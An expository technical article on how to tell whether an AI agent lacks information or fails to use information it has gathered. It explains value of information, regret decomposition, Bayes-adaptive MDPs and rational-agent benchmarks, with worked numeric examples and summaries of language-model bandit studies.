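# Detecting information that AI agents gather but do not use: value of information and regret decomposition

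## Two ways to lose reward: not knowing and not using

An AI agent is any system that repeatedly observes something, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that expresses how good the outcome was. An agent that learns from experience can get less reward than it could have for two reasons. It may never have found out which actions yield high reward, or it may have found out but not used what it learned. The total reward alone does not show which fault an agent has, and the remedies differ. Exploring more would help an agent that lacks information but not one that disregards what it has already found.

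Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, criticise most evaluations of language models for relying on cumulative reward and success rates, which mix the ability to explore with overall performance. An agent may search an environment thoroughly and then fail to use what it finds. The methods for separating failure to gather information from failure to use it draw on decision theory, reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting to collect reward) and behavioural tests of language models.

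### Bandits and decision processes

The simplest setting in which both faults occur is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes an algorithm that has K possible actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's probability distribution, which is fixed but unknown to the algorithm.

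The algorithm observes only the reward of the arm it picked. This makes the problem hard, because an algorithm that always picks arm 1 never learns whether arm 2 is better. An investor who buys one stock each morning has an easier problem, since the evening's prices show how all the other stocks did. Exploration means trying actions to get information, and exploitation means choosing what looks best given the information already gathered. A round used for one usually can't be used for the other.

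In a bandit, a choice affects later rounds only through what the agent learns. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a choice can also change the state of the environment. Each action brings a reward and moves the environment to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent sees the state directly in a standard MDP, but in a partially observable MDP it gets only partial or noisy information about the state, like someone in a maze who can see only the corridor ahead.

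A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end point, and the return is the sum of rewards collected during it. Some authors discount later rewards. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps to 0.86.

### History and belief

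An agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) write it as an alternating sequence of actions and observations, and define a policy as a function that assigns probabilities to the next action given that sequence. When an agent plays the same environment several times, its history also includes the earlier episodes. For language models, Grams and colleagues define the history as all finished episodes plus the current one up to the present step.

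A belief is a probability distribution over whatever the agent does not know, such as the payoff of each arm. The prior is the belief before an observation, and the posterior is the belief after it. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

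For an arm whose reward is either 1 or 0, the calculation only requires counting wins and losses. If every win rate is equally likely at the start, then after w wins and l losses the probability that the next try wins is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). This probability is one half for an untried arm and two thirds for an arm with three wins and one loss. The prior and the history together determine the posterior, so what an agent should believe is well defined, whatever the agent concludes.

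### Regret and its benchmark

Regret is the reward an agent lost compared with a stated benchmark. For bandits the usual benchmark is the best arm, played in every round:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mu^{*} T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here μ(a_t) is the average payoff of the arm chosen in round t, and μ\* is the average payoff of the best arm. In an MDP, the corresponding benchmark is the full-information return, R\*, which is the return of the best policy available to someone who knows the environment completely.

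When the environment changes over time, researchers often use dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for each moment. An agent can do well against the best fixed policy but badly against this changing benchmark, so a regret figure means little unless the benchmark is stated.

Positive regret doesn't prove that an agent made a mistake. Slivkins analyses an algorithm called Explore-first, which tries each arm N times and then plays the arm with the highest average for the rest of the T rounds. With two arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the trial phase adds at most N to the regret. Each later round adds at most an amount of order √(log T / N), because averages over N tries can still rank the arms wrongly. If N is chosen to make the bounds for the two phases equal, both N and the total regret grow roughly as the two-thirds power of T. The regret in both phases comes from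 missing information. Even in the phase that Slivkins calls exploitation, the algorithm makes full use of its estimates but loses reward because they are too rough. The phase in which an agent loses reward therefore doesn't reliably show whether it lacked information or failed to use it.

A learner that starts out ignorant can also be judged against a less demanding standard, the Bayes-optimal agent, which earns the highest expected reward from a given prior, counting what it will learn on the way. This agent explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. However, someone must supply the prior, and the computation quickly becomes impractical. For n arms with rewards of 1 or 0 and a horizon of h rounds, Murphy puts the number of belief states on the order of h to the power 2n.

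### Learning inside the context window

Classical reinforcement learning stores what it learns by changing numbers inside the agent. A large language model also has such numbers, called weights, but training sets them and ordinary use doesn't change them. During a task, the model learns from the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. A program writes the task description and the history into the prompt, the model produces an action, and the program appends the action and its result and calls the model again. Researchers call this procedure in-context learning.

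In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (NeurIPS 2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues ran bandits this way with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their main test had five arms, one of which paid out with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.4. These models are long out of date, but their failures are clear examples of both faults. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 dropped the best arm early and never came back to it in more than 60% of its 20 runs, each of which lasted 500 rounds. In two of the set-ups that asked for a probability distribution over arms, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way, choosing all five arms about equally often even when the results so far already favoured some of them.

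Reward was a poor way to detect either failure over short runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rescaled it so that 0 is the expected result of playing only inferior arms and 1 is that of always playing the best. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a median score of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one. But GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half of five of its ten runs, while the same was true of only 1% of a thousand Thompson sampling runs. The median score didn't reveal these failures because some of GPT-4's other runs had locked on to the best arm by luck. The loss in reward became clear only at 500 rounds.

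### A safe option and a sealed one

A smaller example, without the noise, isolates the difficulty. An agent chooses between two options in each round. The safe option always pays 5. The sealed option pays 10 every time with probability 0.4, or 0 every time with probability 0.6. The agent does not know which at the start, but trying the sealed option once reveals it. An agent that knew from the start would collect 10 per round if the sealed option pays 10, and 5 per round if it pays 0.

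The never-try agent chooses the safe option in every round. The one-try agent chooses the sealed option in the first round, sees its reward, and then chooses the safe option in every later round regardless of that reward. The sealed option yields 4 on average instead of the safe option's 5, so the one-try agent's expected total is 1 lower (49 instead of 50 over ten rounds).

The never-try agent loses reward because it never learns the untried option's payoff. Its choice is reasonable if only the next payoff counts, since a certain 5 beats an expected 4. The one-try agent has the information from the second round on but doesn't use it, so in the lucky case it gives up 5 units in every later round. Advice to explore more would help only the never-try agent.

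In the unlucky case, however, going back to the safe option is right, so the one-try agent behaves as a perfect user of information would. Its fault can show only when the sealed option gives a reward of 10, so an evaluator who tested it on an unlucky draw would find nothing wrong.

### Where information gets lost

An agent can fail to benefit from a piece of information at four points. It may never encounter the information, encounter it but not retain it, retain it but not believe it, or believe it but not act on it.

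The never-try agent is a pure case of never encountering information. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a less artificial case. In its HillSearch task, a model has a limited number of queries to find the highest point. Models often settle early on a local peak and spend most of their remaining queries near it. The paper's closer analysis of these episodes covers a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but across all the tasks and query budgets, the models did worse than simple programs that first explore and then exploit.

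Agents forget partly because of how they are designed. Lu and colleagues point out that no practical agent can store and reprocess an ever-growing history, so its actions depend on the history only through some bounded summary. Their example is the deep Q-network, an agent built for arcade games, which keeps a buffer of recent experience and discards the oldest entry when it adds a new one. Any information not stored in the network's weights by then is lost. A language-model agent also loses information when it notes that it tried the sealed option but leaves out the reward it received. A benchmark built on the full history counts forgetting as a failure to use information, because that history includes everything the agent ever observed, while a benchmark built on the agent's surviving memory would count it as a lack of information.

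An agent can also have the observation in front of it and draw the wrong conclusion. It might see the sealed option give a reward of 10 and attribute this to luck. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared two GPT-4 prompts that differed only in how they presented the past. One listed every round, and the other gave the number of plays and the average reward for each arm. The model abandoned the best arm for the second half of the game in 12% of 40 runs with the list and 3% with the averages. The list contained everything needed to compute the averages, so the model was not missing information, and the researchers suggest arithmetic errors as one explanation. The evidence is weak, because the difference is only about four runs. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) argues that the meanings attached to the options also bias language models' choices. One of its tests writes a first move into the history, always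 the arm that those meanings favour, and records how often the model switches on its next turn.

In the last case, the agent would correctly say, if asked, that the sealed option yields 10, but it chooses the safe option anyway. It may be following a habit or an instruction, planning badly, or holding back on purpose. The one-try agent's actions fit this description, but they fit forgetting and disbelief equally well. To tell which it is, an evaluator needs evidence about the agent's memory and beliefs in addition to its actions.

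Keeping information for a later occasion is different from all four of these. Suppose an agent tries the sealed option in the last round of an episode. Within that episode, the try can only reduce the expected reward, by one unit. If the same sealed option comes back in the next episode, what the agent learned may earn back many times that loss, but an evaluator who stops counting after the first episode will record the try as a waste. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) examines this question for active inference, an approach in which agents choose actions partly for how much uncertainty they remove. Seeking information in this way brings no advantage when the reward function stays fixed across episodes, and it does harm if the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are badly calibrated. It becomes useful when the goals are chosen after the agent has gathered its data. Whether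 information counts as unused therefore depends on which future tasks the evaluator includes.

### What each kind of measure needs

The measures differ in what an evaluator has to supply:

- A value-of-information calculation takes a prior, the payoff of every action in every possible case, and the probability of each observation.
- The regret split that Grams and colleagues propose takes the agent's history, a procedure that makes the best possible use of that history, and the full-information return.
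- The measure in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) takes an estimate of what the agent believes, an estimate of how it values outcomes, and the action it chose.
- Tests with separate tasks take two scores, one from a task that requires the agent to gather information and one from a task that supplies the information.
- Planting tests, such as the one in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), take a task with a known solution, put that solution where the agent can find it, and log separately whether the agent discovers it and whether it then does anything with it.
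- Error counts take the agent's sequence of moves, together with a record of what it had already observed before each one.

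## What a piece of information is worth in one decision

The value of information is the difference between the best expected reward an agent could get with an observation and the best it could get without it. For example, suppose the agent now chooses only once between the safe and sealed options, and can first look inside the sealed one, without losing any reward, to see whether it gives a reward of 10 or 0.

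If the agent doesn't look, its best choice is still the safe option, which gives a reward of 5. If it looks, it should take the sealed option in the 40% of cases where that option gives 10, and the safe option in the other 60%. Its expected reward is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, so the look is worth 7 − 5 = 2.

### Perfect and sample information

A look that settles the question completely provides perfect information. In 1966 the operations researcher Ronald Howard proposed measuring its worth by how much reward a decision-maker would give up to have a clairvoyant resolve the uncertainty, as the blog post *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* recounts. The expected value of perfect information is

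$$\text{EVPI} = \sum_s b(s)\,\max_a R(s,a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

Here b(s) is the probability the agent assigns to state s, and R(s, a) is the reward of action a in that state. In the first term the agent picks the best action for each state separately, while in the second it must pick one action for all states.

Howard pointed out a defect in information theory. It measures uncertainty in bits, but two equally random processes can have very different economic consequences. In the example, the look removes about 0.97 bits of uncertainty, which is its information gain. If the safe option paid 11 instead of 5, the information gain would be the same, but the value of information would be zero because the agent would take the safe option whatever it saw.

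Most observations are less reliable than a clairvoyant. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the more common case in which the decision-maker sees only a sample, or some other imperfect sign of the true state. The expected value of sample information is

$$\text{EVSI} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)\mid o] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)]$$

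where o is what the agent observes. Suppose the look gives the right answer only 80% of the time. It then reports a 10 in 44% of cases, made up of 32% true reports and 12% false ones. After such a report the probability of a 10 is 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, and the sealed option's expected payoff is 7.27. After the opposite report that probability is only 14%, so the agent should stay with the safe option. Its expected reward is 0.44 × 7.27 + 0.56 × 5 = 6, and the look is worth 1.

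At 60% accuracy, the look is worth nothing. A favourable report raises the probability of a 10 to exactly one half, which makes the sealed option's expected payoff 5, the same as the safe option's. The agent has learned something about the sealed option, but not enough to improve its choice.

### Why free information cannot hurt an optimal user

Neither quantity can be negative for an agent that uses information optimally. After any observation, the agent can still take the action it would have taken without it, so the best action given the observation has an expected reward at least as high as that default action's. The same holds on average over all possible observations. Because posterior probabilities average to the prior, the default action's average is its expected reward before the observation. The difference between the two averages is zero if no possible observation would make another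 action better than the default, and positive otherwise.

In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) credits this result to L. J. Savage and I. J. Good, whose 1967 proof gave it the name "Good's theorem". Their version applies to an agent that becomes certain of what it observed and updates by Bayes' rule. Graves extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light that shifts the agent's probabilities without making anything certain.

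The statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information without fixing a particular decision. One source is at least as informative as another if adding noise to the first could reproduce the second. For example, the 80% look is equivalent to a perfect look that someone misreports one time in five. The first source is then worth at least as much as the second in every decision problem. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, and which one is worth more depends on the decision.

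Good's theorem requires that the observation be free in every respect and that making it not affect the events on which the payoffs depend. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. For example, a prize for deciding without the observation would make that conclusion false. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) deals with agents that hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Some decision theories allow such agents to avoid free evidence, and others require them to avoid it. The paper favors the theories that only allow it.

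A more ordinary exception matters for language models. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) note in *CaRT* that extra text in the context can lead a model to rely on something spurious. An actual agent can therefore do worse after receiving free information than before. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only agents that use information optimally.

### What the agent gets out of the look

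*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss from using it optimally. It warns that people may get less than this from an AI system's advice because they misread it or give it too much or too little weight. The part of this value that the agent gets is the realised value of information, and the rest is unused value.

Suppose each of these two agents would take the safe option if it didn't look. The half-switching agent takes the sealed option half the time when it sees a 10, and never when it sees a 0. The reversing agent misreads what it sees and always takes the wrong option.

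| Agent | Expected reward, free look | Realised value | Unused value | Expected reward, look costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | 5 | – | – | 5 |
| Looks and uses the result | 7 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Looks and switches half the time | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Looks and ignores the result | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Looks and reverses the result | 2 | −3 | 5 | 1 |

With a free look, the agent that doesn't look and the agent that ignores the result both earn 5, which is 2 less than the full-information return of 7. The loss is all exploration gap for the agent that doesn't look, because its history-optimal return is only 5. It is all exploitation gap for the agent that ignores the result, because its history-optimal return is 7. In a single decision after a free look, unused value equals the expected exploitation gap.

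If looking costs 1, an agent that looks and ignores the result ends up with 4, one less than an agent that doesn't look. But a low return is still ambiguous, because an agent that pays 3 to look and uses the result perfectly also ends up with 4. That agent used the information well but paid too much for it, and an evaluator who saw only the total could not distinguish it from the agent that paid 1 and ignored the result.

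### When the right choice is no change

As with the one-try agent, a failure to use the result is hidden whenever the look shows a 0, which happens in 60% of cases. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois lecture course on engineering decisions, includes a similar case. An investor already prefers a high-risk stock, and an expert whose forecasts are always correct predicts that the market will rise. The investor buys the same stock they would have bought without the forecast.

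The value of 2 is an average over what the agent might see, calculated before it looks. Once the agent has looked, the value depends on what it saw. Seeing a 0 doesn't change the best choice, so it is worth nothing. Seeing a 10 raises the reward from 5 to 10, so it is worth 5. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.

With imperfect information, the result of a choice is also a poor guide to whether the agent used the information well. In 12% of all cases, an agent that correctly follows the 80% look will take the sealed option and receive 0, when the safe option would have given 5. The information was misleading in those cases, but the agent did not misuse it. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise studies of human-AI teams for often scoring decisions by how accurate they turned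 out to be, instead of comparing them to the best performance possible with the information available at the time.

### Changing the observation

A counterfactual test can show whether an agent used an observation even when its choice did not change. The evaluator changes the content of the observation, keeps the rest of the agent's history the same, and checks whether the action changes. For a language-model agent, the evaluator can copy the transcript up to the decision and replace the 0 reported for the sealed option with a 10. The agent's earlier notes have to be consistent with the replacement, or the test will measure how the agent handles a contradiction.

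Because language models often choose with some randomness, the evaluator needs many runs of each version. Let p be how often the agent takes the sealed option after seeing a 10, and q how often it does so after seeing a 0. Its expected reward works out as 5 + 2p − 3q, so its realised value is

$$2p - 3q$$

measured against the 5 that the safe option pays. Perfect use means p = 1 and q = 0, which gives 2. An agent that disregards the observation has p equal to q, and its realised value can't be above zero. The reverse does not hold. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the agent clearly responds to the look, but its gains and losses cancel out. A change in the action therefore shows that the observation had an influence, and the evaluator still has to check whether the influence was in the right direction and strong enough.

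The test works only if the best action differs between the two versions. If the safe option were worth 11, even an agent that used information perfectly would choose the same action both times. Failing the test doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the observation, disbelieved it or decided not to act on it.

Liu and colleagues build pairs of this kind to train models when to stop asking questions, for example in a simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient. They look for a final question and answer that raise an external model's rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50%, then replace that exchange with one that makes the rate fall below 30%. The model should stop after the original exchange and continue after the replacement. Because the rest of the conversation is identical, the model can't rely on cues such as its length. An evaluator could use the same pairs to test whether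 an agent can detect when it has enough information.

### The rational-agent benchmark

Researchers who study human decisions often can't rerun a person's choice with one fact altered. They can, however, collect many decisions and work out how much information those decisions contain. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, developed a method for experiments in which people make decisions with the help of charts. It compares four scores:

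- The rational baseline is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who knows the prior but doesn't see the chart.
- The rational benchmark is the expected score of the same ideal decision-maker with the chart. The benchmark minus the baseline is the value of information.
- The behavioural score is what the participants actually achieve.
- The calibrated score is what an ideal decision-maker would achieve who saw only the participants' responses, and knew from past data how those responses go together with the true state.

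The calibrated score splits the participants' shortfall in two. Wu and colleagues call the drop from the benchmark to the calibrated score *belief loss*, which occurs because the participants' responses fail to distinguish between situations that the chart distinguishes. They call the drop from the calibrated score to the behavioural score *optimisation loss*, which occurs because the participants didn't turn the information in their responses into good decisions. The two losses add up to the unused value, and Wu and colleagues express each as a fraction of the value of information.

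With the sealed option, anyone who knew the reversing agent's habit could watch it choose, do the opposite and earn 7. Under this method, the agent's belief loss is therefore 0 and its optimisation loss is 5.

The agent that ignores the look always takes the safe option, so its choices don't show what it saw. The method records a belief loss of 2 and no optimisation loss. It would record the same losses for an agent that understood the look perfectly but deliberately took the safe option. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that two-way choices limit the method, because many beliefs lead to the same action. They recommend offering finer-grained responses or asking participants for their beliefs directly. The belief-action gap addresses this problem by estimating the agent's belief separately from its action.

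#### How much is there to lose?

Researchers can also use the benchmark before an experiment to check how much participants stand to gain from the information. In Wu and colleagues' worked example, participants decide whether to salt a car park before a possible frost. Failing to salt loses 100 points if it freezes, and salting loses 10 if it does not. The forecast temperature is always 5°C, but its uncertainty varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally often. Without a chart, the best policy is never to salt, which gives an average score of −7.96. With a chart that shows the uncertainty, the ideal decision-maker salts in the two riskier cases and averages −5.69. The chart is therefore worth 2.27 points. At a plausible rate of pay, this would raise a participant's earnings only from 92.0 to 94.3 cents, so participants would have little incentive to look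 at the chart.

The same calculation changes how published results should be interpreted. Fernandes and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who used one type of chart to decide when to leave for a bus scored above 95% of the optimum in half of their decisions and above 90% in about four fifths of them. Wu and colleagues calculated that a person who never looked at a chart and always left at the best fixed time would reach 92.1%, 90.1% and 96.4% of the optimum in the study's three scenarios. So an agent can score close to the maximum while ignoring everything it observes, and a percentage of the optimum is informative only when compared with the score the agent could have reached without the observation.

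In a second reanalysis, separating the two losses changed the interpretation of an experiment. Kale and colleagues had shown participants charts of a fantasy sports team's predicted scores with and without a new player. Participants decided whether to pay for the player and estimated the probability that the team would score higher with the player. Their decisions scored fairly close to the rational benchmark. Wu and colleagues computed the decisions implied by the stated probabilities, and these scored closer to the baseline, but calibration raised their scores considerably. The participants had taken in much of the information but had trouble expressing it as a probability. Asking people for their beliefs therefore doesn't fully resolve the ambiguity of their actions, because their answers can understate what they know.

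#### Information that decisions leave out

Guo and colleagues extend the approach to people who work with AI systems. They assume that any information a decision-maker uses will eventually show up as variation in the decisions. They then ask how much an ideal decision-maker who already knows those decisions would gain from one more signal:

$$\text{complementary value} = R(\text{decisions and signal}) - R(\text{decisions})$$

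where R is the best expected payoff with the information in brackets. To estimate it, they train one model to predict the true state from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal, and compare the payoffs of acting on each. This takes many recorded decisions with known outcomes, and predictors whose probabilities are accurate.

A large complementary value means that the decisions leave out useful information, but it doesn't show whether the decision-maker ever saw that information. A small value is ambiguous, because the signal may be irrelevant or the decision-maker may have exploited it already, as *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also points out. The reversing agent adds a third possibility. Its choices contain everything the look revealed, so the look has no complementary value, but the agent still does badly. Testing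 signals one at a time can also mislead, because two signals that are worthless alone may be decisive together, like two halves of a password.

Guo and colleagues' clearest example of unused information comes from existing data on deepfake detection, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine. An AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible information value, and unaided human decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, so they would have kept more of the information by repeating those predictions.

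Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first used two features that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret. The first model's complementary value was more than twice as high, at 4.61 percentage points of error compared with 2.00. People's errors fell by almost the same amount, 6.24 points with the first model and 5.96 with the second. The gap widened when the display also highlighted where the AI's prediction added to what people already knew, with errors falling by 6.94 points with the first model and 5.31 with the second. Because the researchers designed the task to contain complementary information, the experiment shows that such help can work, but not how often it would elsewhere.

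### Weighing the price of a look

An agent also needs to judge whether an observation is worth what the agent gives up to get it. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) test this in language models, mainly Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their simplest task has three boxes, one of which contains a prize. The agent can guess immediately or check a box first, and each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on this factor and on how likely each box is to contain the prize.

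Ding and colleagues compared the model's moves with those of a reference policy over 100 such problems. When the prompt gave the probabilities and the model could reason in writing before acting, it matched the policy in 94% of cases and earned an average reward of 0.625, close to the policy's 0.649. Without the probabilities, it matched in 23% and earned 0.476. This drop comes from missing information, since a model that doesn't know the odds can't calculate what a check is worth. When the prompt gave the probabilities but written reasoning was switched off, the model matched in 20% and earned 0.436. This second drop is a failure to use information, since the model had the same probabilities as when it matched in 94% of cases.

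The match rates should be interpreted with some care because the reference policy isn't always the best one. As Ding and colleagues word it, the policy guesses if one box's probability exceeds the discount factor and otherwise checks the most likely box. With three equally likely boxes and a factor of 0.4, the policy checks a box first, which earns at most 0.27 on average, while guessing immediately earns 0.33. The rewards support the same conclusion without depending on the policy.

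In a more realistic task, the model answered factual questions and could first retrieve a document, which again discounted the reward for a correct answer. Retrieval is worthwhile if the chance of a correct answer with the document, multiplied by the discount factor, exceeds the chance without it. The model's stated confidence was a poor estimate of its chance without the document. Ding and colleagues corrected this estimate using a separate set of questions, which cut the average calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029, and put the corrected figure in the prompt. The model then retrieved more often when the discount was small and less often when it was large. Its average reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

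The third task required the model to write code that reads a data file in an unknown format. The file's name gave a hint about the format, and the model could test individual features of the format before running its code or run the code straight away. Ding and colleagues trained one version of the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that included penalties for tests and failed attempts. This version gave the right answer in 99.7% of cases, so it evidently used its test results well. But it always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, even when the penalty for a failed attempt was small. A second version, which also received explicit probabilities for each format, estimated from the file name, varied its behaviour with the penalties and earned a reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first. Both versions had trained on the same examples of file names and formats.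 The first version's actions don't show whether it never learned what the names implied or learned it but didn't use it when deciding whether to test.

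## What information is worth over repeated decisions

An agent that faces the same choice many times can use one observation in every later round. Suppose the agent can learn the sealed option's reward only by choosing it. With one round left, the agent should choose the safe option, but with two rounds left, it should try the sealed option first. It then expects 4 in the first round and 7 in the second, when it knows which option is better, for a total of 11, compared with 10 from choosing the safe option twice. Trying the sealed option lowers expected reward by 1 in the first round and raises it by 2 in every later round.

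### Making the history part of the state

A planner can do this calculation for other tasks by treating what the agent knows as part of the situation the agent is in. This is the idea of the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which dates back to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, consider an agent that has a prior over possible MDPs but doesn't know which one it is in. Each state of the Bayes-adaptive process is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the physical state and h is the entire history. The reward for an action is its expected reward under the posterior:

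$$\bar{R}(\langle s_t, h_t\rangle, a) = \mathbb{E}_{p(M \mid h_t)}\left[R(s_t, a)\right]$$

The posterior also gives the probability of each next state and reward, and whatever occurs becomes part of the history. Ignorance about the environment therefore becomes ordinary chance. For the sealed option, with n rounds left and no try so far, the best expected total is

$$V_n = \max\{\,5 + V_{n-1},\;\; 4 + 7(n-1)\,\}$$

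where 5 + V_{n−1} is the value of playing safe now and 4 + 7(n − 1) is the value of trying now. The optimal policy needs no separate bonus for exploring, because the value of trying already includes the better choices the agent will make later.

A Bayes-optimal agent may never find the best action. In an example from Lidayan and colleagues, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that it can eat, and a nearby bush has a one-in-ten chance of offering better food. Crawling to the bush uses energy and delays the next meal. If the caterpillar discounts later rewards heavily enough, its best policy is to eat the weed and never check the bush. It has positive regret against full information whenever the bush is better, even though it made no mistake.

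### Ten rounds with the sealed option

Over ten rounds, an agent with full knowledge would collect 100 if the sealed option pays 10 and 50 if it pays 0, for an average of 70. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the sealed option in the first round and then chooses the better option, so its expected total is 4 + 9 × 7 = 67. The never-try agent earns 50, and the one-try agent averages 49.

The never-try agent's regret is 20 and the one-try agent's is 21, measured against the full-information return of 70. No learner that starts from this prior can get its expected regret below 3, because finding out what the sealed option yields means giving up 5 in the 60% of cases where it yields 0. Subtracting that 3 leaves 17 for the never-try agent and 18 for the one-try agent. The 17 is unexplored value, which is the 18 that the information would add over nine rounds minus the 1 that the try loses in expectation.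 The one-try agent has already taken that loss, so its whole 18 is unused value.

This difference doesn't show in the totals. A late-try agent plays safe for nine rounds and tries the sealed option in the tenth. It also earns 49, but it has no rounds left to use what it learned.

Lidayan and colleagues give a formula that assigns the loss to individual rounds. The loss in a round is

$$\bar{V}^*(\bar{s}_t) - \bar{Q}^*(\bar{s}_t, a_t)$$

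where V̄\* is the expected reward from this point on under optimal play, and Q̄\* is the expected reward if the agent takes action a_t now and plays optimally afterwards. The expected sum of these losses equals the agent's regret against the Bayes-optimal agent.

The never-try agent loses 2 in each of the first eight rounds, 1 in the ninth and nothing in the tenth, when trying the sealed option is no longer worthwhile. The one-try agent loses nothing in the first round. In each later round it loses 5 if the sealed option pays 10, for an average loss of 2. The two agents lose the same amount on average in most rounds, but only the one-try agent's history contains the sealed option's payoff. In a noisier task, most histories contain partial information about the payoff, so an evaluator couldn't separate the losses this cleanly.

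### Value of information and value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues also split the value of a state in the Bayes-adaptive process into two parts. The *value of information* is the rise in the optimal agent's expected return, from its current physical state, due to what its history contains. The *value of opportunity* is what the same physical state would be worth to an optimal agent that had learned nothing:

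$$\text{VOI}(s, h) = \bar{V}^*(s, h) - \bar{V}^*(s, h_0)$$

$$\text{VOO}(s, h) = \bar{V}^*(s, h_0)$$

Here h₀ is the history at the start. The two parts add up to the full value V̄\*, a lemma that follows directly from the definitions. An agent that has watched television may have a history full of new information, but the value of this information is zero if it can't help the agent get more reward. Being close to a known reward raises the value of opportunity without any learning.

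With nine rounds left, an agent that has not yet tried the sealed option can expect 4 + 8 × 7 = 60. An agent that has just seen a 10 can expect 90, so by this definition its information is worth 30. After a 0 it can expect only 45, so the information is worth −15. The value is negative because the agent has learned that the sealed option pays nothing, not because it would do better to forget what it saw.

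The average of these values is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 15 = 3, well below the 18 in the ten-round calculation, because the two figures use different baselines. The 3 is the agent's gain from already having the information over an agent that must still find it out, while the 18 is its gain over an agent that never will.

The blog post *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* uses the never-learning baseline, subtracting the value of acting without ever observing anything. In the first round, this gives 18 for trying the sealed option but also 15 for playing safe, which teaches the agent nothing. The 15 comes from what the agent would learn by trying the sealed option in the next round. The post reports the same problem in a small maze, where the agent starts between two possible goals and must walk away from both to reach a sign that shows which is real.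 Walking towards the sign has an informational value of 4.5, and walking away from it still has 4.1.

All these values assume that the agent uses its information optimally. After the first round, the one-try agent's history has the same value of information as the Bayes-optimal agent's, although the one-try agent will gain nothing from it.

#### When a bonus makes an agent ignore evidence

Lidayan and colleagues developed the split to explain why designers add extra rewards for exploration or progress, and why these sometimes backfire. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network to play two-armed bandits with ten pulls per game. One arm paid out with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1. When the network also received a reward based on how often it had pulled the first arm to pay out, it learned to stay with that arm regardless of later results, even if it was the 0.1 arm. When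 the extra reward depended only on changes in this count, the network learned faster and still reached the optimal strategy.

The network disregarded evidence in its history if it is judged by the real payouts, but it made no error under the reward it was trained on. An evaluator who finds unused information therefore has to specify which reward the agent failed to collect.

### Why bits are not value

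Trying the sealed option gives the agent 0.97 bits in any round, but those bits are worth 18 in the first round and nothing in the last. Lu and colleagues describe bits as a means to reward and not an end, so an agent has to weigh the benefit of particular bits against what it gives up to get them.

*Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a three-armed bandit whose arms have average payoffs of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. Each pull is equally informative about the arm pulled, so an agent that maximises information gain keeps returning to the third arm long after it is clearly the worst. An agent seeking reward would soon drop that arm and concentrate on learning which of the other two is better.

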